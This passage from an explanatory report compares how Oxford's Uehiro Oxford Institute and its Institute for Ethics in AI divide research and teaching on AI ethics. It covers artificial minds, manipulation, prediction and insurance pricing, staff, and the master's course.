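Other partnerships follow the same pattern. Earp leads the Oxford-NUS Centre for Neuroethics and Society, which studies AI among other subjects. Oxford's psychiatrists set it up in 2024 with the Uehiro institute and the National University of Singapore, where Julian Savulescu has his second chair. The AI institute held an Oxford-Berlin workshop for early-career researchers in January 2025. Ward (2025) wrote in *The Oxford-Berlin Workshop on AI Ethics 2025* that it was meant to encourage collaboration with institutions such as MIT, Stanford and Tsinghua University. Both Oxford institutes list Ward, who signed the piece as a doctoral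 candidate at the AI institute.

Workshops with partners abroad, such as Akita or Berlin, bring in people whom Oxford researchers would not otherwise meet. Philosophers at the two Oxford institutes can simply walk over and talk to each other, and annual reports don't record such conversations. The lack of joint events is therefore only moderate evidence that the institutes have little to do with each other.

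### How each institute describes the other

The strongest claim of a connection is in the AI institute's entry in Mapping the Arts and Humanities, a national directory of research organisations. The entry, last modified in September 2026, describes the institute as working "closely with affiliated Oxford centres", and names the Oxford Internet Institute, the Wellcome Centre for Ethics and Humanities and the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics. The Uehiro Centre's name was almost two years out of date by then, although the list of partners further down the page has the current one.

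The entry describes specific work with the AI institute's other partners. The AI institute develops an annual lecture with the Cosmos Institute, supports a programme for technology leaders at the Aspen Institute, and publishes white papers with a Canadian government department. For the Uehiro institute, the entry has only the general phrase and lists no lecture, programme or paper.

The Uehiro institute makes no comparable claim in its annual reports. The AI institute seems to appear in the 2024-25 report only as a participant in Register's workshop, and it does not appear in the 2025-26 report. Even the note on the festival panel names Véliz without her institute. One shouldn't read too much into this, since annual reports are meant to publicise the work of an institute's own staff. But the reports also describe joint work with other parts of Oxford, such as a three-year programme on vaccines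 and public health with the university's medical humanities hub, so they would very probably have mentioned a similar programme with the Institute for Ethics in AI.

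## How AI ethics research and teaching are divided

Neither institute appears to have published an agreement about which of them should study what. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's deputy director lists AI and digital ethics among the institute's research areas, alongside bioethics and neuroethics, so both institutes work on the subject. Researchers at the Uehiro institute mostly come to AI from medical ethics, moral psychology and older questions about how people may influence one another, while the Institute for Ethics in AI has more people who start from the technology itself, the law or social care. This difference is fairly clear on some subjects but nearly disappears in work on prediction.

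### Artificial minds

The Uehiro Oxford Institute's main project on artificial minds was its part of CAVAA, the European project on aware AI systems, which was due to end in October 2026. The institute planned to study people's judgements about privacy and other values, and hoped the findings would inform policy on AI design and regulation. The team also addressed philosophical questions, such as what it means for an AI system to be aware and whether such a system can infringe anyone's privacy.

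The project needed philosophers as well as psychologists to study privacy, because a survey can measure how many people would mind being seen by a robot, but not whether they have lost any privacy. Suppose a household robot sees its owner undressed, uses the image to steer around them and then deletes it, and no human ever sees it. If the robot is just a moving camera, it's hard to say who has intruded. If it is aware of what it sees, the owner may feel watched, perhaps rightly.

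Raphaël Millière, an associate professor of theoretical philosophy, works at the AI institute on a question that comes before these. The Institute for Ethics in AI describes his subject as the cognitive capacities and limitations of AI systems. An example is whether a chatbot that answers a request sensibly has understood it or has only learned which words usually follow. This matters for surveys of the public about aware machines, because people's judgements may rest on a mistake about what the machines can do.

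The AI institute has a specialist in how artificial minds work, and the Uehiro institute has studied how people react to them, but the split isn't clean. Theodor Nenu, a research fellow at the AI institute, is interested in the ethics of artificial minds as well as the theory. Two of the Uehiro institute's CAVAA papers are also quite theoretical and could have been written by a philosopher at either institute. In "Individuating artificial moral patients" (2025), Chris Register considered how to tell apart AI systems that might matter morally for their own sake. One model can run as thousands of copies, and it isn't obvious whether that would make one such being or thousands. In "Consciousness ain't all that" (2024), Neil Levy questioned how much moral importance consciousness has.

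### Influence and responsibility

Philosophers who write about influence have mostly discussed coercion, manipulation and persuasion. In *Protecting Minds* (2025), Thomas Douglas adds another category, mental interference. According to the Uehiro Oxford Institute's summary, people have a right against actions that significantly alter their mental states through a process insensitive to the reasons for or against the change. For example, slipping an appetite suppressant into your drink changes what you want without giving you a reason, unlike convincing you that a food is bad for you.

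Drugs and brain stimulation without consent are the clearest infringements, but Douglas argues that some psychological influence can infringe the right too. An app that builds a habit through sounds and well-timed rewards is a plausible example, since it would work equally well on people who had good reason to put the phone down. The word "significantly" is important because if small changes counted, advertising jingles and much ordinary charm would violate people's rights.

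David Storrs-Fox, a research fellow at the AI institute, studies what groups made up of both humans and AI agents can do and whether such groups can be morally responsible. For example, an AI system might draft a treatment plan that a doctor then signs, and perhaps neither could have produced the plan alone. If the plan harms the patient, the doctor may have had no realistic way to check every step, and the AI system may not be the kind of thing one can blame. Holding the group responsible would fill this gap in responsibility, but it might also excuse the hospital managers who set up the arrangement.

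Douglas studies the wrong done to the person influenced, and Storrs-Fox studies who must answer for what a group does. A full account of a chatbot that talks someone into a bad decision would need both. The Uehiro institute also studies responsibility. Alberto Giubilini's 2025 CAVAA paper, whose title begins "It is not about AI, it is about humans", discusses "responsibility gaps" in medical AI, cases in which a system does harm and nobody seems to be responsible.

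### Health and care

Hazem Zohny of the Uehiro institute led "Which AI Doctor Would You Like to See?", a study of whether large language models could adopt different styles of medical communication. Members of the public were able to try the styles. One patient may want a blunt prognosis and another a gentle one, and a busy doctor can't always adapt. The risk is that patients will choose the style that reassures them most and come away with too hopeful an idea of their condition. Such a study is most useful if it measures what people understood as well as what they liked.

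Caroline Green, director of research at the Institute for Ethics in AI, works on AI and human rights in health and social care, which includes the everyday help that older and disabled people get at home or in care homes. The institute also reports a paper by her on AI in elder care and a collaboration with FamTech.org on responsible AI in caregiving. Someone who thinks in terms of rights will ask, for instance, whether a resident can refuse a bedroom sensor and still get proper care, even if residents like the sensor on average.

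*Prophecy* (Véliz and Green, 2026), an episode of the AI institute's podcast, discusses Carissa Véliz's book of the same name. In it, Green mentioned people who prefer to discuss their mental health with a machine because they feel less judged. Véliz replied that AI only mimics empathy, and that a system designed to please may comfort people in the short term and harm them later. This challenges projects like Zohny's, because a gentle AI doctor would also mimic empathy. He could answer that a clear and kind explanation is useful whether or not the speaker feels anything, as a well-written leaflet is.

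The comparison suggests only a rough division, with medicine at the Uehiro institute and social care at the AI institute. One of the AI institute's doctoral scholars is in population health. Jemima Allen, who began her research on language models and informed consent as a visiting medical student with the practical ethicists, recently proposed a way to bring "black-box" AI into healthcare. The AI institute's first team had already written about such systems for a medical ethics journal.

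### Prediction

Véliz published *Prophecy* in the United States on 21 April 2026 and in Britain on 7 May. She argues that there are no facts about the future, because it hasn't happened yet, so a prediction is at best an educated guess. Predictions about people differ from weather forecasts because people hear them and act on them. For example, an executive who announces that everyone will soon use AI for everything is trying to sell AI, and listeners who believe the prediction will buy some. Machine learning also makes predictions, by filling in blanks from past data. Véliz therefore thinks prediction is the main ethical problem with AI.

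Her best example is hiring. Suppose that an algorithm rates someone as unemployable and most employers use similar algorithms. That person won't get a job, and the algorithm will look accurate. If it was wrong, nobody will find out, because there will be no record of how the person performed at work. She concludes that we may make predictions about populations, for public health or supply chains, but should not use predictions about individuals to give or refuse them opportunities.

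In *Prediction, Power, and the Fight for the Future* (2026), a review of the book in The Philosopher, Martin Cohen objects that some statements about the future are plainly true, such as that two plus two will equal four tomorrow. This does little to weaken the book's argument, because the hiring example doesn't depend on the claim that there are no facts about the future. Self-fulfilling predictions are objectionable because they do come true. Cohen is more persuasive about the book's closing advice to enjoy the present and ignore the prophets, which is not much use to people trying to stop a war or save a forest. On the podcast, Véliz was less resigned. She urged listeners to defy predictions they dislike and to prepare instead of predicting, though it is hard to prepare without some idea of what is likely to happen.

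Jonathan Pugh's project at the Uehiro institute is much narrower. From September 2025 to August 2028 he is studying personalised pricing in life, critical illness and income protection insurance, according to the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Predictive Technologies, Ethics, and the Future of Insurance*. One strand covers privacy, consent and data, and the other covers fairness, discrimination and solidarity. Pugh plans workshops with people affected by these issues and wants to help insurers and policymakers. He treats insurance as a social good and accepts that better predictions might help customers get policies that suit them.

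Others at Pugh's institute also work on prediction. Roger Crisp named the ethics of predictive technologies as one of the areas the institute was expanding into, and it has hired two research fellows in the field, Kim Leontiev and Joost Mollen. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has been a visiting fellow at the AI institute, working on prediction by AI and people's aversion to it.

There is also at least one apparent disagreement. In 2024 Brian Earp, Julian Savulescu, Dominic Wilkinson and others proposed a "personalized patient preference predictor", a program that would estimate what treatment a patient would want when the patient can no longer say, and called it ethically desirable. Véliz would presumably be suspicious of it, because it makes a prediction about an individual who can't dispute it. But the usual alternative, a guess by a relative or a doctor, is also a prediction. Two students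 on the Uehiro institute's master's course, J. J. Cordeiro and M. Kirjanenko, argued in 2025 that human decision-makers would still be necessary.

### An insurer with a predictive model

Insurance shows how the two approaches differ. Suppose 1,000 people of the same age each want a year of life insurance that pays £100,000. On average, two of them will die within the year, so the insurer must charge each customer £200 to cover its claims, before costs and profit. It then buys a predictive model that puts 100 customers in a group with an 11 in 1,000 risk of dying and the other 900 in a group with a 1 in 1,000 risk. If the model is right, premiums that match the risk are £1,100 for the first group and £100 for the second.

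If everyone pays £200, each of the 900 pays £100 more than their own risk costs, and that £90,000 helps pay the claims of the other 100. *Genomics and Insurance in the United Kingdom* calls this a cross-subsidy. Competition makes it hard to sustain. If a rival with the model offers the low-risk customers £100 and half of them leave, the first insurer has to charge everyone who remains about £282, which gives more of them a reason to leave.

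Pugh considered a similar problem, insurers' use of genetic test results, in *Genetic information, insurance, and a pluralistic approach to justice* (2021), and argued that policy should balance equity, equal access and need. On a natural reading, equity favours the 900, who would otherwise pay for a risk that isn't theirs. Equal access favours the 100 if they can't afford £1,100. Need depends on what happens to people without cover, and a parent with a mortgage has more to lose than someone with no dependants. A regulator who wanted to respect all three principles might let everyone buy a modest policy at the common price and let insurers use the model only for larger policies.

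The political philosopher Martin O'Neill wanted a bigger change, towards sharing risk outside the market. Pugh objected that this would transform insurance and that it relied on a single contestable theory of justice. In *Genetic information, social justice, and risk-sharing institutions*, O'Neill replied that several plausible theories support it. Pugh then explained, in *Genetic exceptionalism, revisionism, pluralism and convergence in the ethics of insurance* (2022), that he had argued only that justice doesn't count unequivocally against insurers' use of genetic results. This leaves open how he would balance the principles for a model that draws on far more than a genetic test.

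In *AI is the new Oracle of Delphi. That's bad news*, an essay for The Economist, Véliz (2026) begins with the prediction and asks whether individualised premiums are fair when the principle of insurance is to pool risk. She adds that a prediction of disease may raise someone's premium, strain their finances and make them ill from stress. She also argues that customers can't contest a price that comes from a pattern in the data instead of a clear criterion. By her distinction between populations and individuals, the £200 premium is acceptable because it requires only the death rate of the whole group, but the £1,100 premium is not.

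But £1,100 is also based on a death rate. The model doesn't predict that any particular one of the 100 customers will die, and about 99 of them will probably survive the year. Insurers have long charged older people and smokers more on the same basis. If Véliz objects to the model because it makes predictions about individuals, it seems she must also object to premiums based on age. Her point about contesting decisions is a better reason to treat the two differently. Customers can check that the insurer has their age right, but they can't contest an unexplained correlation among thousands of variables.

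Pugh could accept that point, since his project also covers consent and the use of data. But if the model is accurate and the insurer can explain it, Pugh's principles might allow the higher premium, at least for large policies, while Véliz could still object that the prediction is self-fulfilling. The strength of that objection depends on how much the decision contributes to the predicted outcome. When an algorithm rejects job applicants, it directly causes the unemployment it predicted, but an extra £900 a year would have to damage people's health considerably to affect the death rate.

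Pugh points out that some countries ban insurers from using predictive genetic results and that Britain restricts their use through a voluntary code, which corrects Véliz's further claim that we have no rules for prediction. But these rules cover only genetic data. An insurer might estimate some of the same risks from shopping records or a fitness tracker, so Véliz's call for a wider debate still makes sense.

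### Staff and visiting fellows

The institutes differ more in who they employ than in what they study. Ignacio Cofone, a professor of law and regulation of AI at the AI institute, has proposed a framework for regulating "dark patterns", designs that steer users into choices they might not otherwise make. Two of the institute's postdoctoral fellows work on law, one of them on AI in criminal justice. The computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt heads its work on human-centred AI, and three of its doctoral scholars are computer scientists.

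The Uehiro institute has doctors and moral psychologists, but does not seem to have a comparable post in computer science. Its fellows in predictive technologies include Leontiev, who is qualified as a solicitor and barrister in Australia and has practised technology law.

The AI institute also brings in people from outside universities through its Accelerator Fellowship Programme, which lists 15 fellows. They include Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI; Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister; and Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League. Others are artists, or work for charities and labour organisations. The programme is working with the BBC on a project about AI, truth and young people. The Uehiro institute had 46 visitors in 2025-26. Many were students and academics, but they also included an official from the Cabinet Office, the department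 that supports the prime minister.

### Teaching

The Uehiro institute runs a taught degree that covers AI ethics, and the AI institute does not appear to have one. The degree, described in the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *MSt in Practical Ethics*, is a part-time master's that takes two or three years. Students take a compulsory module on ethical concepts and methods, choose five of eight optional modules and write a dissertation. They come to Oxford for an intensive week per module, which suits people with jobs. The AI institute offers doctoral supervision and scholarships, and some of its philosophers teach Oxford undergraduates.

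Two of the options are Artificial Intelligence Ethics and Data Ethics. In its 2025-26 report the institute called them the most popular modules on the course. The course had 108 applications for an intake of 28. Outside speakers came from Google DeepMind, the Tony Blair Institute and Thames Valley Police. The institute runs the degree with Oxford Lifelong Learning and draws on the expertise of Oxford's Ethox Centre, but it doesn't name the AI institute as a partner. Some of the students go on to do research on AI. Beatrice Marchegiani, for example, published a paper in 2025 on how chatbots undermine their users' autonomy and was offered a place on Oxford's doctoral programme.

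The Uehiro institute also devoted its 2025 short course for the public, Bitesize Ethics, entirely to AI. The topics included relationships between humans and AI, data privacy and automated moral reasoning. More than 120 people registered, and 86 per cent of the participants were outside the United Kingdom. The institute said that the theme had attracted people who needed AI ethics for their professional development, and that few courses served them.

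In December 2025 the Uehiro Oxford Institute advertised two research fellowships to support the master's course. *Career Development Research Fellows X 2* (2025) required candidates to have a doctorate in AI ethics, data ethics, neuroethics or the philosophy of psychiatry. The institute could therefore have filled both posts without hiring anyone who works on AI, and in April 2026 it had yet to make the appointments. Still, it was willing to hire its own specialists in AI ethics even though Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI already had many, which suggests that the two had not agreed to divide the subject.
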